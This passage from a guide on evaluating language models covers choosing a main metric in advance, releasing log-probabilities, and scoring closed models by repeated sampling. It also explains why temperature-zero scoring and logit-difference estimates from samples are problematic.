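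The best protection is to let only the main metric decide whether the original claim stands, and to use the second only to narrow that claim. In the example, Y's lead on logit difference limits what the researcher may say about X, but it doesn't become the new main claim. The risk of a false positive on the main claim then stays at 5 per cent however many other metrics the researcher computes. If a later metric looks more interesting, the researcher can test it on new prompts. The International Network similarly advises evaluators who revise their procedure to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

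Readers can't easily verify that a researcher chose the metrics in advance, because someone could try ten in an afternoon and write the plan that evening. Releasing the log-probabilities therefore matters more than a dated plan, since it lets readers compute the metrics the researcher left out. Reporting a single metric wouldn't remove the temptation to pick a favorable one, and would only hide which others the researcher had tried.

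### What if the model is closed?

Many commercial interfaces don't provide log-probabilities, but researchers can follow most of the rules without them. They can still state the claim, fix the scoring rule, report the chance level and sample size, compare models item by item, and publish the generated answers.

Repeated sampling can replace the mean probability, but it takes more computation. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, drawing two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half. More draws can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of the example, a temperature of zero turns every probability into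 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour that the researcher is measuring.

Logit difference is harder to recover from samples. If Paris has a probability of 0.5 and Rome 0.01, 20 samples have an 82 per cent chance of containing no "Rome", which would leave the logarithm of the ratio undefined. A report on a closed model should usually omit this metric and limit its claims to how often the model gives each answer.

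A study that compares open and closed models should score all of them by sampling in its main comparison, so that the scoring method doesn't create a gap between the two groups. It should report the open models' probabilities separately. A closed model's developer has access to its log-probabilities and could publish them for the answers on a few hundred test prompts without releasing the weights or changing the public interface.
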